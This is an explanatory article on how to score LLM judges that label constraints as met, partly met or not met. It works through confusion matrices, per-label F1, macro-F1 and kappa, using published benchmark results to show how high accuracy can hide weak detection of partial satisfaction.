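# Why high overall accuracy can hide weak detection of partial satisfaction in LLM judges

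## How an LLM judge is scored on single constraints

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses another model's response. It often checks the response against one requirement at a time and marks each as met, partly met or not met. If only 5% of the requirements are partly met, the judge can agree with human graders on about 95% of all requirements without detecting any of the partly met ones.

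Researchers turned to LLM judges largely because human graders are slow and expensive. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 500 instructions, compared experts, crowd workers and GPT-4 as graders on 50 of them. Three experts needed 24 hours of work, worth about $1,416, to grade the responses of five models. GPT-4 took one hour and cost $19.40, and its answers matched the experts' pooled labels 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 that used an LLM judge on a clinical or healthcare task. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compared, judge and experts agreed between 66% and 96% of the time.

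### Why judges check one constraint at a time

A constraint is one requirement that a response must meet. Papers on grading rubrics usually call it a criterion. One InFoBench instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each starting with the word CUSTOMER and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. Qin and colleagues split it into eight yes/no questions, such as whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether the summary has two sentences. A grader who gives the whole response a single mark must decide how much a missing number or an overlong summary matters, and two graders can easily disagree.

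The same team tested whether people agree more when they answer separate questions about a response than when they give it one overall mark. Three experts first marked every response from 1 to 5, then answered the separate questions. The researchers used each set of grades to determine which of two models had done better on an instruction, or whether they had tied. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when raters always agree), was 0.284 with the overall marks and 0.532 with the separate questions.

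LLM judges show a similar gain. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a biomedical benchmark, replaced free scoring on a few abstract dimensions with five to eight fixed criteria per question, each marked met, partial or not met. The rank correlation between different judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82. However, this correlation only measures agreement among language models, which could all make the same mistake.

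In two studies, judges also agreed more closely with human experts when they graded each criterion separately. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of clinical cases, found a correlation of 0.54 between physicians' scores and scores built up from single criteria, compared with 0.26 for a judge that gave one holistic score. Both figures are rough because they come from only 50 cases. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) found that, on content-writing tasks, a judge's kappa with expert annotators was 0.49 when it simply picked the better of two answers and 0.79 when it graded the answers on every criterion before giving its overall verdict.

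These results all concern which response won or how high it scored. Either can be right even when the judge's verdicts on individual constraints are wrong, because credit wrongly given on one constraint can cancel credit wrongly withheld on another. To check those verdicts, researchers need a human label for every constraint.

### Verdicts and gold labels

The judge receives the instruction, the response and the list of constraints, and returns one verdict per constraint. In the three-label format, the verdict is yes, partial or no, where partial means that the response meets only part of the constraint. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses this format to test the judges rather than the models they grade. A verdict is correct when it matches the gold label, which is the human label for that constraint.

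Gold labels are usually less certain than the name implies, because people disagree about constraints too, so someone has to choose the reference. Qin and colleagues took the majority vote of their three experts. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians grade the same criteria independently. It scored each physician against the shared judgment of the other two, or against a fourth physician's ruling where those two disagreed.

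This choice can change the result substantially. Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The difference is smaller in *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design software specifications. Two people each graded the same 852 criteria, and the majority verdict from nine LLM judgments matched one person on 92.4% of them and the other on 89.7%. On the 763 criteria where the two people agreed, it matched them 95.8% of the time. So a judge looks better when the gold labels cover only undisputed cases. Excluding disputed cases probably removes borderline ones first, and these likely include many of the partly met constraints.

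### A worked example

Take an invented judge that has given verdicts on 100 constraints, of which 80 have the gold label yes, 12 have no and 8 have partial. A confusion matrix counts how often each verdict fell on each gold label:

| Gold label | Verdict: yes | Verdict: partial | Verdict: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76 | 3 | 1 | 80 |
| Partial | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| No | 3 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
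| Total | 84 | 6 | 10 | 100 |

Each row of the matrix contains the cases with one gold label, and each column contains the cases with one verdict. Correct verdicts are on the diagonal. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) instead puts verdicts in the rows and gold labels in the columns, so it helps to check the layout of a published matrix.

Accuracy is the share of all constraints on which verdict and gold label coincide:

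accuracy = correct verdicts / all constraints = (76 + 2 + 8) / 100 = 0.86

Lee and colleagues call this quantity the Constraint-level Judge Accuracy Ratio (CJAR). They pool the constraints of all responses before dividing, so a response with ten constraints counts five times as much as one with two. Accuracy also weights the 14 errors in the example equally, so marking a plainly violated constraint as yes lowers the score as much as marking a partly met one as yes.

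**Reading along a row.** The partial row shows what became of the eight constraints that humans labelled partial. The judge recognised two, marked five as yes and marked one as no. Recall is the share that it recognised:

recall = correct verdicts for a label / gold total for that label

Recall for partial is 2 / 8 = 0.25. The row also shows the direction of the misses, which recall leaves out. In five of the six misses, the judge gave the response a better label than the correct one.

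**Reading down a column.** The partial column starts from the judge's side. It gave six partial verdicts, of which two were right; three of the others fell on constraints that the response had fully met, and one on a constraint that it had not met at all. Precision is the share that were right:

precision = correct verdicts for a label / total verdicts with that label

The judge's precision for partial is 2 / 6, or 0.333. When it returns a partial verdict, the gold label is more often yes than partial.

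Calculating precision from a column of the matrix requires the actual counts. Lee and colleagues rescale every row of their matrices to sum to one, which makes recall easy to read from the diagonal but hides precision. In the invented matrix, only two of the six partial verdicts were correct. If its rows were rescaled the same way, the partial column would read 0.04 for gold yes, 0.25 for gold partial and 0.08 for gold no, and a reader might think most partial verdicts were correct, because the table would no longer show that 0.04 is three of 80 constraints and 0.25 is two of eight.

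**F1 for each label.** A judge could reach perfect recall on partial by answering partial every time, at a ruinous cost in precision. The F1 score guards against this by combining the two in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For partial that gives 2 × 0.333 × 0.25 / (0.333 + 0.25) = 0.286. One can also get there straight from the counts, by doubling the correct verdicts and dividing by the sum of the row total and the column total: 2 × 2 / (8 + 6) = 0.286. The same steps for the other labels give:

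| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76 / 84 = 0.905 | 76 / 80 = 0.950 | 0.927 |
| Partial | 2 / 6 = 0.333 | 2 / 8 = 0.250 | 0.286 |
| No | 8 / 10 = 0.800 | 8 / 12 = 0.667 | 0.727 |

F1 depends on the four wrong partial verdicts and the six missed partials only through their sum, as Opitz points out. A score of 0.286 therefore does not show whether a judge uses the partial label too rarely or too often, or whether it labeled the missed cases yes or no, both of which can be read from the confusion matrix.

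**Macro-F1.** The plain average of the per-label scores is the macro-F1:

macro-F1 = (0.927 + 0.286 + 0.727) / 3 = 0.647

This average weights each label equally, so the score on eight partly met constraints counts as much as the score on 80 fully met ones. Heidelberg University's *Macro F1 and macro F1* explains the reason for equal weighting with gemstones found in the dirt. Rubies and emeralds are rare and quartz is common, but a person who wants to tell gemstones apart may care about all of them equally.

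Differences in how macro F1 is calculated can make published scores less comparable. A judge that never returns partial has a precision of zero divided by zero on that label, and *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) follows the convention of setting precision and F1 to 0 in such cases. The paper also describes a second formula with the same name, which averages precision and recall across labels and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the invented judge, this gives 0.650 instead of 0.647. The gap is usually small, but with three labels it can approach 0.44, and the two formulas can rank classifiers differently. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores because the other formula gives higher scores to classifiers with heavily skewed errors.

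Macro-F1 also depends on the number of labels. Yan and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.76 for their grader, compared with 0.89 between two physicians, but their criteria are either met or not met, so the average includes no score for partial satisfaction. Random guessing can score about 0.5 with two labels but only about 0.33 with three, according to Opitz's analysis. A 0.76 on two labels is therefore a weaker result than a 0.76 on three.

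**Cohen's kappa** measures how much two raters agree beyond what would be expected if each assigned labels at random but kept its own label proportions. It equals (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so a judge that does no better than chance scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1.

For the invented judge, chance agreement is the sum of the products of the row and column shares for each label: 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.08 × 0.06 + 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.689. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.689) / (1 − 0.689), or 0.55. Kappa is also lower than raw agreement in real studies. In *SLR-Eval*, a single LLM judgment agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.74, and a study in the review by Li and colleagues had 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. For three or more raters, researchers often use an extension called Fleiss' kappa, which Qin and colleagues used to compare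 overall marks with separate questions.

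## What counts as partial satisfaction

A recall of 0.25 on the "partial" label shows a weakness in the judge only if the responses with that gold label really did meet their constraints in part, and the judge and the human annotators used the same boundaries for the label. Annotators work from written definitions, which differ between benchmarks.

### The written definitions

In MCJudgeBench, Lee and colleagues tell annotators to answer "yes" when a response clearly satisfies the constraint, and "no" when it clearly violates the constraint or leaves out what it asks for. Annotators answer "partial" only when there is clear evidence that the response partly meets the constraint. They assess one constraint at a time, look only at the instruction, the response and the constraint, and give no credit for good writing. The judge's prompt contains nearly the same rules.

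All three definitions depend on the word "clear". An annotator who cannot tell whether a vague sentence meets a constraint has no clear evidence for any label, and there is no default label. Lee and colleagues concede that "partial" can be hard to tell from "yes" or "no" in borderline cases, and that some constraints have several reasonable readings.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checks whether research reports written by AI agents contain particular pieces of knowledge taken from Wikipedia. A criterion is partially satisfied when the report covers a substantive part of the required knowledge but omits an essential detail or qualification. Merely mentioning a related entity or discussing the topic in general terms earns no credit. Suppose a criterion requires the report to explain that the creator of the computer game *Hack* rebuilt an earlier game, *Rogue*, from memory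 after losing access to it. A report that says only that *Hack* is a recreation of *Rogue* would probably count as partial, but one that just lists both games would not.

These definitions draw the line between yes and partial in different places. Huang and colleagues count a criterion as satisfied when the missing detail is inessential, so the annotator has to decide what is essential. Read literally, the MCJudgeBench wording rules out a yes if the response falls short of the constraint at all. Within DRBench Pro, the instructions for the judge and the annotators also differ slightly. The judge's prompt requires a 0 when a core claim in the report contradicts the criterion, even if the report covers related content, but the published criteria for annotators have no rule about contradiction. A careful annotator could therefore rate a report with the right event but the wrong date as partial,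 while a judge that followed its prompt exactly could give it a 0.

The widest definition comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that answer a question from retrieved documents and cite them. A human assessor compares an answer sentence with the passage it cites. Full support means the passage backs all the information in the sentence, and partial support means it backs some of it. The supported part doesn't have to be substantive, so one confirmed fact in a long sentence is enough to count as partial support.

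The share of partial labels varies accordingly. They make up 33 of the 653 gold labels in MCJudgeBench (5%) and 1,652 of the 6,742 labels that TREC assessors assigned from scratch (25%). Much of this gap probably comes from the material, since answer sentences often contain several claims, but TREC's looser definition must add to it.

MCJudgeBench takes its easy and hard splits from InFoBench, where Qin and colleagues counted even a minor deviation as "no". Two experts had to agree that the requirements were atomic, meaning they couldn't usefully be split further. A truly atomic requirement leaves little room for partial satisfaction, and only 17 of the 467 constraints in these two splits (3.6%) have the gold label "partial". In the complex split, which comes from ComplexBench, 16 of 186 constraints (8.6%) have that label.

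### Doubt, half marks and split votes

"Partial" describes how well the response meets a requirement, not how unsure the judge is. A poem either has fourteen lines or does not, so a judge that gives even odds on the count has not found partial satisfaction. But a judge limited to yes, partial and no has no way to answer "cannot tell", so it may use partial to express doubt, and the verdict alone does not reveal whether it has. Thakur and colleagues told their judge, GPT-4o, to use its best judgment when unsure, which discourages abstention but does not rule out partial as a hedge. The demand for clear evidence in MCJudgeBench seems better suited to keeping doubt out of the label.

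DRBench Pro's judge prompt and the TREC support metrics both convert a partial label to 0.5. This number is a convention for adding up verdicts, not a measurement of quality. A sentence gets 0.5 whether one or four of its five claims are supported. Thakur and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer in which one citation gives full support, one gives partial support and the last sentence has no citation. The total is 1.5 points. Dividing by the two citations gives a precision of 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a recall of 0.5.

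The value of the label can change within one evaluation. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, kept the 0.5 weight for citations but counted partial support as no coverage when they checked whether an answer covered the required facts.

Finer scales also have boundary problems. *AuthTrace* (2026) scored answers about an author's collected writings from 0 to 3, and one annotator rescored 200 answers that an LLM judge had already graded. The annotator and the judge differed mainly over whether an answer deserved a 1 or a 2, a boundary the paper calls inherently subjective. A grader who uses a partial label only has to establish that the response meets some of the constraint and misses some of it, without making that choice.

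Disagreement among annotators also differs from partial satisfaction. Suppose a constraint asks for a short summary, the response runs to 120 words, and two annotators answer yes while a third answers no. The majority label is yes and the average is 0.67, but nobody judged the constraint partly met. The annotators disagreed about what "short" means. Conversely, three annotators can agree that a response is partial because it supplies a name and omits a date. A dataset that turned split votes into partial labels would mix ambiguous constraints with incomplete responses, and a judge could not detect the ambiguous constraints by reading the response more carefully.

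### Hard cases

The missing date is the easiest case because the constraint has two separable parts, and an annotator can point to the one that is present and the one that is missing. This is partial satisfaction under MCJudgeBench's definition, and also under DRBench Pro's if the date is essential. When there are only two labels, someone has to decide which one such a response gets. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) explicitly counts a criterion with several mandatory conditions as satisfied only when the response meets all of them.

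Without a rule for partly met criteria, graders may score them differently. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three LLM judges with expert annotators on 100 samples. The judges agreed with the experts 89–98% of the time when the experts found a violation, but only 22–49% of the time when the experts considered a criterion satisfied. The paper suggests that the judges were stricter about partial fulfilment, though the comparison does not test this explanation. If it is right, much of the apparent judge error comes from the lack of a written rule.

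A response that covers nine items out of ten is harder to judge, because the verdict depends on how the constraint uses the number ten. If the constraint is to discuss ten named countries, a report on nine of them has met most of a requirement that can be divided, so "partial" fits. If the constraint is to write exactly ten hotel reviews, a response with nine fails because the count is wrong. If each review must be one sentence long, Qin and colleagues state explicitly that a single longer review means the constraint is not met.

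MCJudgeBench annotators apparently reasoned the same way about a prohibition. One instruction asks for two grammatical sentences that avoid the letter "e". The response's first sentence contains no "e", but its second is "A fox hops near a lone tree". Ten of the response's thirteen words comply, yet the gold label is "no". This makes sense if the constraint is a ban, which one violation breaks. But an annotator who applied it to each sentence separately could point to clear evidence that half the response obeys it, and the written definition of "partial" doesn't exclude that reading.

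A 52-word response meets no part of a 50-word limit, though its closeness is easily mistaken for partial satisfaction. The most natural label is "no", but a lenient annotator may give partial credit because the response is only two words over. Counting the conditions met is not a reliable test either. If the constraint were 40 to 50 words, it could be split into a minimum and a maximum, and 52 words would satisfy the minimum. But every number satisfies at least one of those two bounds, so no response could completely fail a range under this method.

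A mostly formal tone has no obvious parts to count. A letter with two formal paragraphs and one full of slang can reasonably be called partial, because an annotator can mark which parts comply. But if a letter is slightly too casual throughout, whether it passes depends on the reader's standard. People agree less on constraints like this. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three annotators graded 100 pairs of responses against a checklist. Their kappa was 0.619 on the pass/fail items overall, and they agreed only weakly on several dimensions of style. Qin and colleagues had a similar problem with the word "helpful" in their easy set.

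Another MCJudgeBench example involves missing content. The instruction asks for an age rating for a violent video game, followed by an unemotional explanation of at most 50 characters. The response gives only the rating. Annotators labelled three constraints no: that there be an explanation, that it not exceed 50 characters, and that it be unemotional. Logically, the last two are vacuously true, since a missing explanation has no characters and no attitude. The annotators' convention is defensible, because a user who asked for a short explanation did not get one, and both the annotation rules and the judge's prompt treat missing content as a no. Still, a judge that answered yes to the last two constraints would be marked wrong on both over a logical technicality, and a judge that chose partial as a compromise would add two false partials.

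Before blaming the judge for a wrong partial verdict, one has to ask whether the constraint is divisible, whether one exception breaks it, and how to judge it when its subject is absent. MCJudgeBench's written instructions to the judge cover only the last question.

### How far annotators agree

Annotator agreement on MCJudgeBench was high overall, but this is very little evidence that annotators apply the "partial" label consistently. Three annotators independently labelled a shared 10% of the instances in each split. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.877, and Cohen's kappa for the three pairs ranged from 0.812 to 0.929.

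The reason is the size of the sample. A tenth of the benchmark is about 65 constraints, and if the subset resembled the whole, about 55 of them were yes, seven were no and three were partial. Suppose that annotator A uses exactly those labels. Annotator B agrees on every yes and every no, but labels two of the three partials yes and the third no. Then:

observed agreement = 62 / 65 = 0.954

chance agreement = (55 × 57 + 7 × 8 + 3 × 0) / 65² = 0.755

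kappa = (0.954 − 0.755) / (1 − 0.755) = 0.81

Two annotators who never agree on a partial label would thus reach almost exactly the lowest published kappa. On a subset of this composition, the MCJudgeBench kappas of 0.929, 0.887 and 0.812 correspond to roughly one, two and three constraints that the annotators labeled differently. All, some or none of those disagreements may have involved partial labels.

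The overall kappa cannot show how well people agree on the partial label. To measure that, one can compute F1 on partial between two human annotators, with the second in the judge's place. The result is a human benchmark for the judge's own F1, which is zero in the invented example. A judge at 0.4 would be close to human performance if two people reached only 0.5, but would have a serious problem if they reached 0.9.

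DRBench Pro has a much larger check, in which ten annotators with PhD-level training worked on 3,695 report-criterion pairs drawn from 12 reports. Two people labeled each pair without seeing each other's label or the judge's verdict, and a third settled disagreements by returning to the relevant passages. The two initial labels agreed with a kappa of 0.841. Even if only 5% of the pairs were partial, there would be about 185 of them, so chance matters far less than in MCJudgeBench. But the common labels can dominate kappa even in a large sample. If one annotator labeled 45% of pairs yes, 50% no and 5% partial, and the other agreed on every yes and no but split the partials evenly between yes and no, kappa would still be about 0.90.

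Adjudication is arguably a better reason to trust these gold labels than the kappa, since disputed pairs get another reading, but it is expensive. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* had two groups label its entire benchmark and adjudicated every disagreement, which took about 500 hours of skilled work, worth about $24,500. Even with only two labels and an explicit rule for compound criteria, the groups agreed on 90.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.808. The tasks differ too much to rank the benchmarks by these figures, but people evidently still disagree when there is no partial label. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) nevertheless says that partial credit introduces ambiguity.

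### When the human label is the mistake

In the TREC 2024 study, Thakur and colleagues examined the disagreements between human assessors and GPT-4o. They collected answers from 45 submitted systems on 36 topics. To keep the work manageable, both the assessors and GPT-4o judged only the first passage cited for each sentence. On 22 topics, with 6,742 sentence-passage pairs, the assessors chose labels without seeing GPT-4o's. On the other 14, with 4,165 pairs, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it.

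When humans and GPT-4o labeled pairs from scratch, they chose the same label for 56% of them. The matrix below shows each combination of labels as a share of all 6,742 pairs. Some cells come from subtracting published percentages from the label totals, so their last digit is approximate.

| Human label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
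| Partial support | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
| No support | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| Total | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

If we treat the human labels as correct, GPT-4o identified 49% of the partial support cases, and only 33% of its partial support verdicts were right. Its F1 score was 0.39 for partial support, compared with 0.70 for full support and 0.52 for no support. GPT-4o gave a higher label than the human on 31% of pairs and a lower one on 13%.

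Partial support is one of the two labels in 83% of the disagreements. Some concentration is inevitable on a three-level scale, because every one-step disagreement involves the middle label. Two raters who assigned labels at random in these same proportions would have partial support in about 65% of their disagreements. The observed rate is about 18 percentage points higher, a real excess but a smaller one than the 83% alone suggests.

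The largest single group consists of pairs that the human assessor labelled no support and GPT-4o labelled partial. The wording of the instructions does not seem to explain this. The assessors' definition of no support requires a completely irrelevant passage, while GPT-4o's prompt requires only that the passage support no part of the sentence. The stricter definition should have made the assessors more reluctant to choose no support, but they chose it almost twice as often as GPT-4o did.

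Agreement rose to 72% on the topics where assessors saw GPT-4o's label. This is limited evidence of the label's accuracy, because assessors may keep a suggested label when they are in doubt, and the topics were also different.

To find out who was right, the researchers had an independent human judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch, 15 per topic. For pairs from the first condition, the human agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time, and chose the remaining label in the other 18%. For pairs from the second condition, agreement was 52% with GPT-4o and 37% with the original assessor. After correcting for chance, agreement with GPT-4o was still low (kappas of 0.29 and 0.27), while agreement with the original assessors was about what chance would produce (−0.03 and 0.07).

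The examples suggest that some assessors overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage and answered "no support" where the passage plainly supported the sentence. One assessor found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives exactly those ages. Other assessors appear to have relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o instead missed unsupported claims at the end of a sentence, failed to distinguish police from security specialists, and wrongly labeled passages "partial support" when they shared a sentence's theme but backed none of its content.

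The 0.39 is therefore not a valid measure of GPT-4o's ability to detect partial support, because many of the apparent errors were errors in the reference labels. If the labels on which GPT-4o and the original assessors agreed were correct, and the independent human was right about the rest, then GPT-4o was right on roughly 78% of the pairs in the first condition and the original assessors on roughly 70%.

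The match rates cover all labels together, so they do not show whether GPT-4o's partial verdicts in particular were right. The independent human labelled half of the disputed pairs full support, whereas GPT-4o labelled about half of them partial. The re-examination also depends on one person and leaves out every pair on which the first two raters made the same mistake.

The TREC error rate also does not apply to MCJudgeBench or DRBench Pro. TREC assessors had to search passages of 500 to 1,000 characters for each sentence, and there was no routine second reading. The MCJudgeBench annotators agreed much more closely on their shared subset, and Huang and colleagues had disputes adjudicated. A low partial F1 is therefore better evidence of judge error on those benchmarks than at TREC, although considerable doubt remains for MCJudgeBench because its check included only a handful of partials.

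Thakur and colleagues also gave the disputed pairs to a second model, Llama 3.1 405B. Its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 in the first condition and 0.46 in the second, well above the independent human's. This agreement is not necessarily further support for GPT-4o, because two language models may share an interpretation that people do not.

### Clearer rubrics and agreement with people

Rewriting a constraint more clearly might help when judges and annotators interpret it differently. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested a version of this remedy in October 2026. Five judges from three providers first applied each part of a rubric to a development set. An editor model then rewrote the parts on which the judges disagreed most, using the disputed cases and the judges' reasons, and added examples of passes and fails on which all five judges had agreed. The editor was given no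 human labels. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other parts, chosen at random.

The procedure worked as intended on SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings from 1 to 5. Agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (on the same scale as kappa), rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the random parts produced almost none of this gain. But agreement with the experts did not detectably change (the rank correlation moved by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, of medical conversations and of chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that Han and Kim had fixed in advance.

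Han and Kim explain that an editor without human labels cannot determine which reading the annotators intended, so it can make an ambiguous rule precise but give it the wrong meaning. In the "e" example, an editor might add that a prohibition is partly met when most of the text obeys it. Five judges could then agree on "partial" and all contradict the gold label. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among judges to find ambiguous rules, and a small set of human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what those rules mean.

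The evidence is indirect, since none of the three datasets uses the labels yes, partial and no. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, and on the medical data the procedure changed only five of 34 criteria. There may also have been a change too small to detect. Still, the SummEval result is a good reason to check judges against people even when the judges agree, whether that agreement comes from better instructions or, as with Llama and GPT-4o, from similar models.

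Some errors do not depend on how a judge interprets the criterion. While testing their setup, Han and Kim gave the judges a criterion that a response meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. One response consisted entirely of requests for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, but then marked it as meeting the criterion.

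## Measured performance on yes, partial and no

MCJudgeBench measures how often judges choose the right label when partial is one of the options. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on it, four of them both with and without reasoning, for 11 runs in total. With reasoning on, a model works through the problem in text before giving its verdicts.

### The test set and the judge's task

The benchmark has 141 instructions with 653 constraints. Of these instructions, 100 come from InFoBench (48 easy, 52 hard) and 41 from ComplexBench. The ComplexBench instructions combine constraints in more complex ways and average 228 words, compared with 39 for the easy InFoBench instructions and 60 for the hard ones. Lee and colleagues left out Chinese-language material and task types that often require cultural knowledge missing from the prompt.

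Of the 653 constraints, 190 ask for a particular piece of information or section. Others concern the kind of text (118), factual accuracy or plausibility (99), faithfulness to supplied material (88), counts (76), format (70), style (51) and specific words (25). The numbers add up to more than 653 because 64 constraints have more than one type.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote one response to each instruction. Lee and colleagues chose it on purpose, because a stronger model would satisfy nearly everything and leave the judges few failures to find. Even so, the annotators decided that its responses fully met 85% of the constraints:

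| Split | Instructions | Yes | No | Partial | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 48 | 120 | 6 | 5 | 131 |
| Hard | 52 | 293 | 31 | 12 | 336 |
| Complex | 41 | 142 | 28 | 16 | 186 |
| All | 141 | 555 | 65 | 33 | 653 |

Partial is the rarest label in every split, and all 33 partials are failures of a small model. When a larger model only partly meets a constraint, the failure may be harder to spot, for instance when a long and otherwise complete report omits one qualification.

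The judge's prompt tells the model to act as a strict evaluator and label all of a response's constraints in one call. Grading several constraints together can lower accuracy. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that every judge tested this way did worse on coding transcripts once a call contained four or five criteria. But those transcripts averaged 49,000 tokens. On research reports of about 7,000 tokens, the effect was small and went in both directions, so grading constraints together probably matters little for MCJudgeBench.

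### Accuracy and macro-F1 in 11 runs

The runs below are in order of accuracy. Lee and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. The counts of correct verdicts follow from the published accuracies, assuming every run returned a verdict on every constraint.

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Correct of 653 | Macro-F1 | Rank on macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
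| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 0.858 | 560 | 0.598 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 0.855 | 558 | 0.518 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 0.853 | 557 | 0.529 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 0.848 | 554 | 0.603 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 0.836 | 546 | 0.569 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 0.828 | 541 | 0.637 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0.822 | 537 | 0.585 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 0.821 | 536 | 0.607 | 3 |
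| GPT-5.2 | On | 0.809 | 528 | 0.616 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 0.775 | 506 | 0.592 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | None available | 0.770 | 503 | 0.441 | 11 |

The judges rank differently on accuracy and macro-F1. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest accuracy (0.858) but only the fifth-highest macro-F1 (0.598). Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning has the highest macro-F1 (0.637) but is sixth on accuracy (0.828). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without reasoning has the largest gap in rank, placing second on accuracy and tenth on macro-F1. Even its accuracy is unimpressive, since a judge that answered yes to every constraint would score 0.850.

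Qwen3.5-4B may also have an advantage because it belongs to the same model family as the model that wrote the responses. Lee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges favour text resembling their own output. Such a preference would probably produce more yes verdicts, which are right 85% of the time here.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not always lead when a measure gives rare labels equal weight. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of recall on met and recall on not met. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both research reports (94.7 against 89.4) and coding transcripts (86.5 against 83.0). These tasks differ from those in MCJudgeBench and have no partial label, so Sonnet's lead on MCJudgeBench could still come from better handling of partial satisfaction, or it could be chance.

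### Scores on each label

Lee and colleagues plotted F1 scores by label for several representative judges. The scores are high on yes, lower on no and by far the lowest on partial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning has the most even scores across the labels, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B score well on yes but much worse on partial. The confusion matrices for all the runs usually show the same weakness on partial, and most judges label a partly met constraint as yes more often than as partial.

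The per-label results appear as charts, without a table of values. But accuracy and macro-F1 together set a ceiling on the F1 for partial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning gave 541 correct and 112 wrong verdicts. Only 98 constraints have the gold label no or partial, so at least 541 − 98 = 443 of the correct verdicts were on yes. F1 for yes would be lowest if all 112 errors involved that label, either as the gold label or as the verdict:

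F1 for yes ≥ 2 × 443 / (2 × 443 + 112) = 0.888

The three F1 scores add up to 3 × 0.637 = 1.911, which leaves at most 1.023 for no and partial together. Partial scores lower than no, so its F1 is at most half of that, or 0.51. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.34 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.24 for Llama 3.2 3B. The real scores must be lower, because a judge would reach its ceiling only if it did equally well on no and partial.

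### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning raised macro-F1 in all four models that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it, and raised accuracy in three of them. The last column below comes from a separate test in which each judge graded the same material five times at a temperature of 1. It gives the share of constraints on which the judge's verdict changed at least once.

| Judge | Change in accuracy | Change in macro-F1 | Unstable verdicts, off → on |
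|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +0.034 | +0.024 | 9.5% → 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.007 | +0.030 | 5.7% → 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.026 | +0.018 | 2.9% → 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −0.019 | +0.051 | 7.4% → 14.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained the most macro-F1 even though its accuracy fell from 0.855 to 0.836, a loss of 12 correct verdicts. The most likely explanation is that it gave yes verdicts less often when it reasoned, so it lost some correct ones but did better on the rarer labels. The averages cannot show whether it improved on partial or on no.

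All four judges improved, but that could have happened by chance. If each judge were independently as likely to improve as to get worse, all four would improve one time in 16. The judges also graded the same constraints, so a few unusual cases could have helped all four.

Reasoning also seems to help some newer judges when they have only two labels. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents on everyday and work tasks, compared judges with human pass/fail labels on 402 criteria. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right on 78.6% of them without reasoning and 81.4% with high reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve with more effort, scoring 84.25% at low effort and 83.50% at high. It is unknown how much of this would carry over to a partial label.

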